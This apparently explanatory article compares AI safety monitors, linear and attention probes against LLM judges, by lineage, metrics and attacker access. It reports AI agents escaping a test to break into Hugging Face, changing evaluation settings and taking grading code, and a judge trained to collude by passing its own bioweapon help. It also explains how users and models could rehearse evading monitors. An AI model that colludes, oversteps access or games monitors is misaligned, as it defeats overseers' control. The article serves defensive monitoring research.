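# Should a Safety Monitor Share Weights with the Model It Monitors?

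## What a safety monitor is and what it can share with the model

A safety monitor is a system that runs alongside a language model and checks its inputs, outputs or internal computations for signs of harm. Developers use monitors because they cannot yet train a model to refuse every harmful request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives this reason for building monitors for Google's Gemini models. Most monitors are language models or use one, so their designers must choose between the monitored model itself, a related model, and a model that another organisation trained from scratch.

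*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares two common ways to build a safety monitor. A developer can give a language model, called a judge, the text of an exchange with written instructions and use its answer as the verdict. Or the developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that the monitored model computes as it runs.

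### Tokens, weights, activations and the forward pass

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. The model also writes in tokens, one at a time.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Developers can also train existing weights further, which is called fine-tuning. Several models fine-tuned from the same base model share a lineage.

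Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token while it runs. The model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers for every token, changes the list and passes it on. Activations depend on both the weights and the text, so they differ with every exchange.

A forward pass is one run of the tokens through all the model's layers, ending in a prediction of the next token. The model has to make these passes to write anything, so the activations already exist and a probe needs little extra compute to read them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, monitored a model with 80 layers, and their main probes read only layer 31.

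### What happens after a flag

A monitor usually produces a score. The operator picks a threshold, and any exchange that scores above it is flagged. How the system responds to a flag is a separate decision. The system can block the reply, stop an answer partway through, or stop an agent (a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or an email account) before its next step. It can also escalate the case to a human reviewer or to a monitor that is more expensive to run, or simply record the exchange for later review.

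The action a monitor triggers determines how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Blocking a harmless request annoys a customer, whereas escalating one only uses some computation or a reviewer's time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design tested at Anthropic in which a monitor that uses little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a better one. That rate was fine for escalation but would be far too high for refusals.

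### Six degrees of sharing

"Sharing weights with the model" covers several quite different arrangements. From the most sharing to the least, they are:

1. **A probe on the same forward pass.** The monitor reads activations that the monitored model computes anyway. Only the small classifier is new.
2. **The same model reviewing itself in the same conversation.** The model takes an action, and a follow-up question asks it whether the action was safe. Its own earlier turns are still in view.
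3. **The same weights in a fresh context.** A new conversation presents the material to the same model as something submitted for review.
4. **A judge fine-tuned from the same base model.** One descendant of the base model serves users and another rates exchanges.
5. **A smaller model from the same developer.** Training data and methods probably overlap. The two models may or may not descend from one base, and with a closed model, which people can reach only through its owner's service, outsiders often cannot find out.
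6. **A model of unrelated lineage.** A different organisation trained it from scratch.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) defines a model's lineage by where its original training came from, so a model distilled from Alibaba's Qwen (trained to imitate Qwen's outputs) counts as Qwen even if another company sells it under a different brand.

The options on the list differ in more than their weights. Self-review in the same conversation and review in a fresh context use the same weights but give different verdicts. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own earlier turn. They call this self-attribution bias. Merely telling the model that it wrote the action had little effect. So evidence against a model reviewing itself mid-conversation is not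 necessarily evidence against using its weights in a judge.

Published work often describes monitors as separate or external, and these usually fall in the middle of the list. The "external" classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues are fine-tuned versions of Claude Haiku that guard Claude Opus, a larger model from the same company. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Gemini 2.5 judges, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself in a fresh context. Academic experiments more often include monitors at the far end of the list. McKenzie and colleagues monitored Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with the same model, smaller Llama models and Google's Gemma models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, judge the actions of a Qwen model.

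Monitors described as "diverse" can also share a base model. Jha points out that an earlier set of twelve monitors, originally presented as evidence for the value of diverse monitors, all ran on GPT-4.1-mini. They differed only in their prompts and fine-tuning.

### Two threats

Monitors guard against users who misuse the model, for instance to get help with a cyberattack, and against the model itself, when it sabotages a task, works around a restriction or deceives the people it works for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *International AI Safety Report 2025* between safeguards against misuse and safeguards against malfunction, though they also count honest factual errors as malfunction. Success against one threat does not show that a monitor can handle the other. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, covers attacks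 that users direct and leaves deliberate evasion of the monitor by the model as a separate question.

Sharing weights looks helpful when the threat is a user trying to misuse the model. The user may disguise a request, but the model has to understand the request to fulfil it, and this leaves traces in its activations. A judge with the same weights also has whatever knowledge the model used to see through the disguise, which a weaker judge built on a different model may lack.

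The same overlap becomes a liability when the model misbehaves. If the fault lies in the weights, a judge that runs on those weights has the fault too. It might overlook the misbehaviour, or it might knowingly let it through, which is collusion. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that FAR.AI's researchers trained to collude. As a judge, it rated nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always passed as safe those in which it had itself helped with biological weapons, even though no transcript was labelled with its author. Because the researchers trained this behaviour in, the demonstration shows that such a judge can exist and can look reliable in ordinary tests, but it is not evidence of how often the behaviour arises by accident.

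The worry matters in practice because developers already use AI for much of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they are automating oversight internally, and includes verifying that the supervising systems are trustworthy among its research priorities.

Sharing with the model when guarding against users, but not when guarding against the model itself, is a reasonable starting point, though both rules have exceptions. A probe shares more with the monitored model than any judge does, but it does not rely on the model's own verdict, so a model disposed to answer "safe" does not defeat it just by giving that answer. Sharing can also hurt against ordinary misuse. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that when a user words a harmful request more mildly, the model's internal measure of harm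 drops, the model complies, and a probe that relies on that measure also misses the request. However, separately trained judges missed many of the same requests.

### The case for each side

The argument for reusing the model is that a probe can use information that the model represents internally but does not output. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given the goal to only one of them, so only that model's denials were lies. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

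*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out a theoretical objection to probes. A model computes its activations from the text, so for a fixed model they contain no information about an exchange that the text lacks, and an ideal reader of the text could do at least as well as any probe. This is correct, but the ideal reader would have to account for the model's weights. In the hidden-goal test, the difference between the lie and the honest answer lay in the weights, so a judge that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. The objection is stronger for harms that are visible in the text, such as an agent deleting files it should have left alone. A good enough judge could match a probe on these, and the probe's advantage is that it takes little compute to run or is easier to train.

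The argument for an unrelated judge is that it does not inherit the model's faults. Some faults do seem to pass between related models. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up one of that model's traits, even though the outputs have no apparent connection to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is observed most consistently when both models derive from the same one.

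Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false statements. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, but these pairs accepted the same false statement about as often as pairs from one family. Protection against collusion is a stronger reason to want an unrelated judge, but the experiment covered only unintentional errors and leaves open whether such a judge provides it.

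### Miss rate, false positive rate and AUROC

We can compare these designs by their miss rate, the share of harmful cases a monitor fails to flag, and their false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold to make a monitor stricter lowers its miss rate but raises its false positive rate.

A false positive rate can look tiny and still swamp an operator, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor then flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless exchanges. Even if it also catches all ten harmful ones, only about 1% of its flags are real. In general, where $p$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

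$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

With harm this rare, lowering $f$ raises that share far more than lowering $m$. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones. If only 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors flagged each kind at the same rate as in the study, 1.6% of the assignments they flagged would be sabotaged.

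Researchers often report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how any of them will behave in use.

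A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low false positive rate. If 8 of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92 score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that keeps the false positive rate at 5% or less must be above some of those 8, and therefore above every harmful case, so the monitor catches nothing. Something similar happened in an experiment by Gao, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. A milder case appears in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). If 2% of runs were attacks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would raise about twelve false alerts for each real one at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks.

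The miss rate at a stated false positive rate is more useful. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe missed 57% of these conversations and their best judge missed 45%.

Whether the false positive rate is measured per check or per task also matters, because a monitor may check an agent dozens of times during one task, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt the work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a safe sequence triggers the monitor at any step. Gao calculates that with a 5% false positive rate per check and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. To keep false alarms at 0.1% per task over the same ten checks, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.01% per check.

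## Settling who the monitor must withstand and what they can reach

A monitor's miss rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will catch someone trying to evade it. That depends on what the attacker can see, query and change. A monitor that works well against one attacker may be useless against another, so an operator has to specify the attacker's access before comparing designs.

### Customers of a closed model

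The weakest attacker, and almost certainly the most common, is an ordinary customer of a closed model. They can send text, read the model's answers and refusals, and notice when a monitor cuts an answer off, but they never see weights or activations. They can also try repeatedly, and they learn one yes-or-no fact about the monitor from each attempt.

How much they learn depends on the service. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026 describes checks for misalignment that run alongside agents built on GPT-6 Astra. The checks can raise an alert or stop the conversation for review. Because they run asynchronously, a customer whose conversation stops can't easily tell which message caused it, but a harmful step may also be complete before the check is.

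An attacker learns more from a monitor's score than from a block, because the score shows whether a small change of wording made any difference. Since June 2026, OpenAI's customers have been able to request scores from its public moderation model for both their input and the model's output. The moderation model is a product for developers and may not be what guards the service. But if the private monitor descends from the same model, or learned from the same labels, customers can use the public one to practise evading the private one.

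Anthropic's customers have a similar opportunity, since they can buy access to Claude Haiku, the starting point for Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers. Haiku's answers are only a rough guide to what the classifiers will do, because private fine-tuning turned the model into those classifiers.

OpenAI gives approved security teams access to models that it trained for tasks such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). A monitor for these customers can't treat an attack on software as misuse in itself, so a stolen account of this kind is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Other customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't store their exchanges. Anthropic now combines this "zero data retention" with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).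 If the provider keeps no record, nobody can check later for misuse that the monitor missed.

### What token probabilities gave away

Some services also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each candidate was to be the next token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer with ordinary access could use some of these probabilities to recover part of the model itself, provided that the service also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

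A language model's prediction for a prompt $p$ has the form

$$f(p) = \operatorname{softmax}(W\,g(p)).$$

Here $g(p)$ is the list of the model's $h$ activations after its last layer. The matrix $W$ turns them into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers recovered $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. For two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, this cost less than 20 dollars. They also found $h$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost under 2,000 dollars in queries, but they did not extract it.

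Someone who has recovered $W$ in this form and can see the scores for enough tokens can also recover the final-layer activations $g(p)$, again up to an unknown linear transformation. That is enough to train a simple probe on the final layer. The attack doesn't expose the middle layers, where McKenzie and colleagues put their main probes, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it past a single layer.

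OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers told them about the problem. OpenAI now shows customers of its newest models even less, and GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says their absence began with o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. The user who filed the bug report *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get token probabilities from GPT-4.1, and from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. An assessor therefore has to check whether the exact model and settings return them.

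OpenAI may have had reasons other than preventing extraction for leaving token probabilities out of its reasoning models. The only explanation in the error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* is that the customer requested them from a reasoning model.

Customers can also copy a model's behaviour by distillation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes, from OpenAI's safety documentation, that the company strengthened its protections against this in November 2026. A copy is useful for rehearsing attacks on a judge that reads text. It is much less useful against a probe, because the copy has its own weights and computes different activations even when it produces similar text.

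### Customers who can fine-tune a closed model

A customer with fine-tuning access can change a closed model without seeing its weights. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them.

A customer's training affects a probe more than a judge. The probe reads activations from the model the customer is training, so the training may shift those activations until the probe no longer fits them, whether or not the customer intends it. A judge runs on its own copy of the weights, which the customer's training doesn't change, even if the judge and the monitored model share a lineage. To keep a probe reliable, the provider would have to retest it on each customer's version of the model.

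This position is disappearing at OpenAI. According to the schedule in its *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

The remaining fine-tuning access covers only older models. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only o4-mini and variants of GPT-4.1 could be fine-tuned, and OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of o4-mini to shut down in October 2026. Other fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so their monitors have to keep working until then. Other companies set their own terms, and an operator who builds on their models should ask about them.

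### Open weights behind a private monitor

Many companies host open-weight models for paying users and can add their own monitors. Their users know far more about the system than a closed model's customers do, but not everything.

Suppose the host uses a linear probe, the simplest kind. For a text $x$, the probe computes

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot a_\ell(x) + b\big),$$

and the host flags the text if $s(x)$ is above a threshold $t$. Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, $w$ holds one learned number for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A user who downloads the model can compute $a_\ell(x)$ for every layer and any text they like. So they have the features that the probe reads. They don't have the trained probe, which consists of $w$ and $b$, and they don't know which layer or threshold the host chose.

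They can try to make up the difference by training a substitute probe on their own examples of harmful and harmless text. This should work fairly well, because both probes are trained to detect the same distinction in the same numbers. But many values of $w$ can separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, and two probes that agree on ordinary text may disagree on an attacker's strange inputs. Only measurements of attack transfer can show which of these effects matters more. In an encouraging early result, *Activation Monitoring* found in 2024 that its probes withstood attacks better than text classifiers did at every level of access.

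Even a poor substitute lets the attacker experiment in private. Suppose the host's monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each attempt, independently of the others, and the host closes an account at the first flag. An attacker who needs ten live attempts to learn what works has a $0.5^{10}$ chance, or about 0.1%, of completing them unflagged. An attacker who has already experimented in private and needs only one live attempt has a 50% chance, even if the experiments did not make that attempt harder to detect.

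The host can regain some secrecy by fine-tuning the model and keeping the new weights private. The activations users compute on their own machines will then differ somewhat from those on the host's servers. The host can also retrain the probe periodically, so that what attackers have learned about the old one becomes outdated.

### Guard models and their public ancestors

A judge also has public and private parts. Many hosts don't train a judge from nothing but start from a guard model, a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The best-known guard models are open-weight, and so are the models they came from:

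- Meta built the first Llama Guard from Llama 2. Llama Guard 3 descends from Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down and retrained version of Llama 4 Scout.
- Alibaba built Qwen3Guard from its Qwen3 models, in three sizes.
- OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, in two sizes.

If a host runs one of these models unchanged, attackers can download the judge and test against it as often as they want. They still lack the threshold and any instructions the host has written. More is hidden from them with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the operator writes and supplies with each request, than with a guard model that has fixed categories of harm. But an attacker can guess most of what a policy on a topic such as weapons would forbid.

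A host that fine-tunes a public model on private data is better off, because the attacker then has only the judge's starting point. The protection depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model. Light fine-tuning probably leaves most of the original's blind spots in place, and the attacker can look for those in the public model before sending the host any requests.

A monitor's lineage is separate from its secrecy. If a host guards a Llama model with an unmodified Qwen3Guard, the judge's unrelated lineage may help against faults that related models share, but anyone can download that judge. A private probe on the same Llama model shares far more with the model it monitors, but the attacker does not have it. An operator who chooses an unrelated judge to prevent attackers from knowing what they face also has to keep its weights, or at least some fine-tuning of them, private.

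Public guard models still have some use, since plenty of misuse comes from people who will never bother to download one. But a host should measure the miss rate assuming that a determined attacker has a copy.

### People who have downloaded the weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the probe and the judge, so no monitor design protects against them. The only protection left is whatever the developer trained into the model, and the user can try to train that away too.

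A host's monitor protects the host's own service, but a person it blocks may be able to get the same help from the same model elsewhere. The monitor still stops people who can't afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models themselves, and other hosts may have monitors too. How much the monitor reduces misuse overall depends on how many of the people it stops have no alternative.

### Thieves and insiders

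A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can run it with no monitor, just as someone who downloads an open model can. An insider with the right permissions may not need to take the weights, because they could read the monitor's threshold, exempt an account or turn the monitor off. Which model the monitor was built from makes no difference in either case. It helps to limit who can reach the monitor and to keep that access separate from access to the model.

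Probes are especially easy to steal because they are tiny. For a model with 8,192 activations per token, a linear probe is 8,193 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at the same precision. Limits on large data transfers might therefore slow the theft of a model or a large judge, but they would not stop anyone from taking a probe.

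Two cases became public in October 2026. In one, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a company conference room, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* reports that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and products. OpenAI found no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

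The other case involved Cathedral, a security startup whose AI agents got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software from outside suppliers and reached meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up. Anthropic also says its security monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were.

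These are the companies' own accounts, and two incidents can't show how often weights get stolen. Both suggest that internal conversations are easier to reach than weights. Those conversations may be enough for an attacker to learn which model a judge runs on, or roughly where its threshold is. It would be safer to assume that attackers know a monitor's design and to rely only on its weights staying secret.

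### The model as an agent inside its developer

The last position is that of the monitored model itself, when it works as an agent on its developer's own systems. Its permissions determine what it can see and change. An agent that only edits documents can do little to a monitor, but one that helps with AI research may be able to read the monitor's code or work on the data that will train the next version.

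A model normally can't inspect its own activations as numbers, so it can't directly see what a probe reads. It can more easily predict a judge with the same weights, because its own assessment of whether a reviewer would object to an action is likely to be close to the judge's, unless the developer has fine-tuned the judge or given it unusual instructions. To predict an unrelated judge, the model has to rely on general knowledge of how such judges behave. A model that could use this information would not necessarily do so.

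Agents have already reached systems that their developers meant to keep from them. Claude gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in apparently happened several days before OpenAI knew of it, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, as state attorneys general pointed out in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The incident shows that developers sometimes leave out a monitor where an agent is most likely to do damage, but it isn't evidence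 that agents can beat those classifiers, since they weren't in use.

Another event that month is more relevant to monitors. OpenAI says, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Developers may keep safety monitors on systems similar to those that hold grading code. OpenAI's November safety documentation, which Mowshowitz also quotes, describes stronger internal security against both malicious people and "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior".

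### What each attacker would still lack

The table applies when the operator has fine-tuned its judge and kept the new weights private. If the judge is an unmodified public guard model, anyone can get its weights, and an attacker lacks only the instructions and the threshold.

| Position | Probe | Judge of the same lineage | Judge of unrelated lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | The activations, the trained probe and the threshold | The judge's weights, instructions and threshold, though a related model may be on sale | The judge's weights, instructions and threshold, and often any idea which model it is |
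| Customer who can fine-tune a closed model | The activations and the trained probe, though training can shift what the probe reads | The judge's weights and any way to change them | The judge's weights and any way to change them |
| User of a hosted open-weight model | The trained probe, its layer and the threshold, but not the activations | The judge's private fine-tuning, instructions and threshold, but not its base model | The judge's private fine-tuning, instructions and threshold, and perhaps the identity of its base model |
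| Someone running downloaded weights | Nothing, because they can leave the probe out | Nothing, because they can leave the judge out | Nothing, because they can leave the judge out |
| Thief or insider | Nothing when running a stolen copy; against the developer's service, the trained probe if access to it is separate | Nothing when running a stolen copy; against the service, the judge's fine-tuning if access to it is separate | Nothing when running a stolen copy; against the service, the whole judge if access to it is separate |
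| The model working as an agent | A view of its own activations, and the trained probe, unless its permissions reach them | The judge's instructions and fine-tuning, unless its permissions reach them | The judge's weights and instructions, unless its permissions reach them |

All three designs hide nearly everything from customers of a closed model, so secrecy is a weak reason to prefer one of them. The monitor's lineage matters more when the attacker already has the monitored model's weights, or is the model itself, which runs on them. The host of an open-weight model should assume that an attacker among its users has the weights, since anyone can download them.

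## Reading the model's own activations with a probe

A probe is quick to train because the developer fits only a small classifier and leaves the language model unchanged. The hard parts are choosing the training examples and combining thousands of per-token scores into one decision.

### From labelled exchanges to a running probe

The developer starts by collecting exchanges and labelling them harmful or harmless. Language models now do much of this work. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write requests with high and low stakes and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They dropped requests rated 4 to 7 because these were ambiguous. They also dropped requests that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor", since a probe could have learned the words instead of the stakes.

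Next, the developer runs every exchange through the monitored model and stores the activations from one or more layers. Middle layers are a common choice. Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

Then comes the classifier. The linear probe described earlier can score each token $j$ from its activations $x_j$:

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad p_j = \sigma(s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_j}}.$$

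Here $p_j$ is the probability of harm. The developer combines the token scores of exchange $i$ into one score, converts it to a probability $p_i$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

The developer sets the threshold using exchanges left out of training, and weighs how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

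Finally, the probe has to run while the model writes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop a reply before the next token, but the model has to wait for it, and the operator must decide whether the reply should continue if the probe doesn't return a result in time. An asynchronous probe adds no delay, but the reply continues while the probe runs.

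### Combining the scores of many tokens

An exchange has one label but may have thousands of tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining their scores, known as pooling. The crudest rule uses only the last token. Of the six rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared, this one did consistently badly. The main alternatives are:

- **Mean.** The probe averages the token scores, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$. For a linear probe this gives the same result as scoring the average activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the tokens first, which also allows a heatmap of the words behind a verdict.
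- **Moving average.** The probe updates $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$ at every token, starting from $m_0 = 0$, and takes the highest value it reaches. Kramár and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$.
- **Attention.** The probe computes a weighted average, $\sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot x_j)$, with weights $a_j = e^{q \cdot x_j} / \sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}$. It learns both $v$, which scores each token, and $q$, which determines how much the token counts.
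- **Maximum of rolling means.** The probe averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens hides a few harmful tokens in a very long prompt. Suppose 200 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt are harmful and score +5 each, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with nothing harmful in it. Weighting the scores by attention helps only a little, because the weights always add up to 1. Even if each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens together get only about 2% of the total.

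Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but one spurious token is enough to raise an alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of being flagged. Real tokens aren't independent, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with length. A moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$ offers little protection because the newest token counts for half. If one token scores 20 and its neighbours score 0, the moving average reaches 10. A rolling mean over ten tokens reaches only 2, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more still gets its full score.

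### Long prompts on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues measured these effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes designed to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. They deliberately made the test data different from the training data, since real traffic would differ too. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data added harmful requests buried in long prompts full of code, harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The ordinary traffic in the test also came from a different Google product than the training traffic.

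The table compares the probes with the three Gemini judges. The last column is a weighted average of the error rates on all the test sets, with the same heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
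| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

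The simple probes failed much as one would expect from the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes missed nearly every long attack. The moving average caught almost all of them, but it raised many false alarms and flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

Including long prompts in the training worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the pooling also worked. The researchers' preferred probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed only 3% of the long attacks without training on any long prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to search for better programs, found another design that did about as well.

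The best probes had slightly higher overall error than the best judges. The paper says that one probe outperformed every language model, but the reported errors are 2.50% for that probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences are small and the error bars are wide, so it is fair to call the probes and judges comparable.

The preferred probe and Flash performed differently on some kinds of traffic, though. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. On harmless conversations of the same kind, the probe flagged 11% and Flash flagged 20%. Operators should therefore compare monitors on traffic like their own rather than on an average someone else has weighted. These results informed Google's decision to run probes on Gemini's public services, although the probes did little to stop attackers who adapt.

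### False alarms and misses on high-stakes conversations

Mean pooling did much better in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. It came close to attention pooling, their best rule on the development data. Attention probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike the training set. The researchers' explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a cyberattack request can sit in one sentence of a long prompt. So the best pooling rule depends on whether the harm is spread out or concentrated.

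They also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to find out what misleads an attention probe:

- The word "emergency" caused a false alarm. The probe flagged a user who had picked up a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging the message when the researchers removed the word.
- Humour could lower the score of a prompt with high stakes.
- Ethical wording had a similar effect. The probe missed prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering".
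- A harmful request could get a lower score when it came after a harmless one, such as a request for a holiday itinerary.

Attention can cause such a miss. In one prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" got a high score for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the prompt as low-stakes.

Learning from just 32 examples from the service where they would run improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B used as a judge. The judges had no such examples to learn from, so this does not show that probes benefit more from them than judges would.

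### More complex classifiers

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each activation separately. It can't learn that two activations matter only in combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added terms for such combinations. With $z$ as the average of the activations over all tokens, their probe computes

$$s = b + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k.$$

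The first two terms are the ordinary linear probe. Squaring $u \cdot z$ produces products of pairs of activations, cubing it produces products of three, and so on. Giving every pair its own weight would take about 34 million weights for a model with 8,192 activations per token, so the researchers used only 64 learned directions $u$ for each power. They trained one power at a time and kept the earlier terms fixed, so the probe can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the rest only for doubtful prompts.

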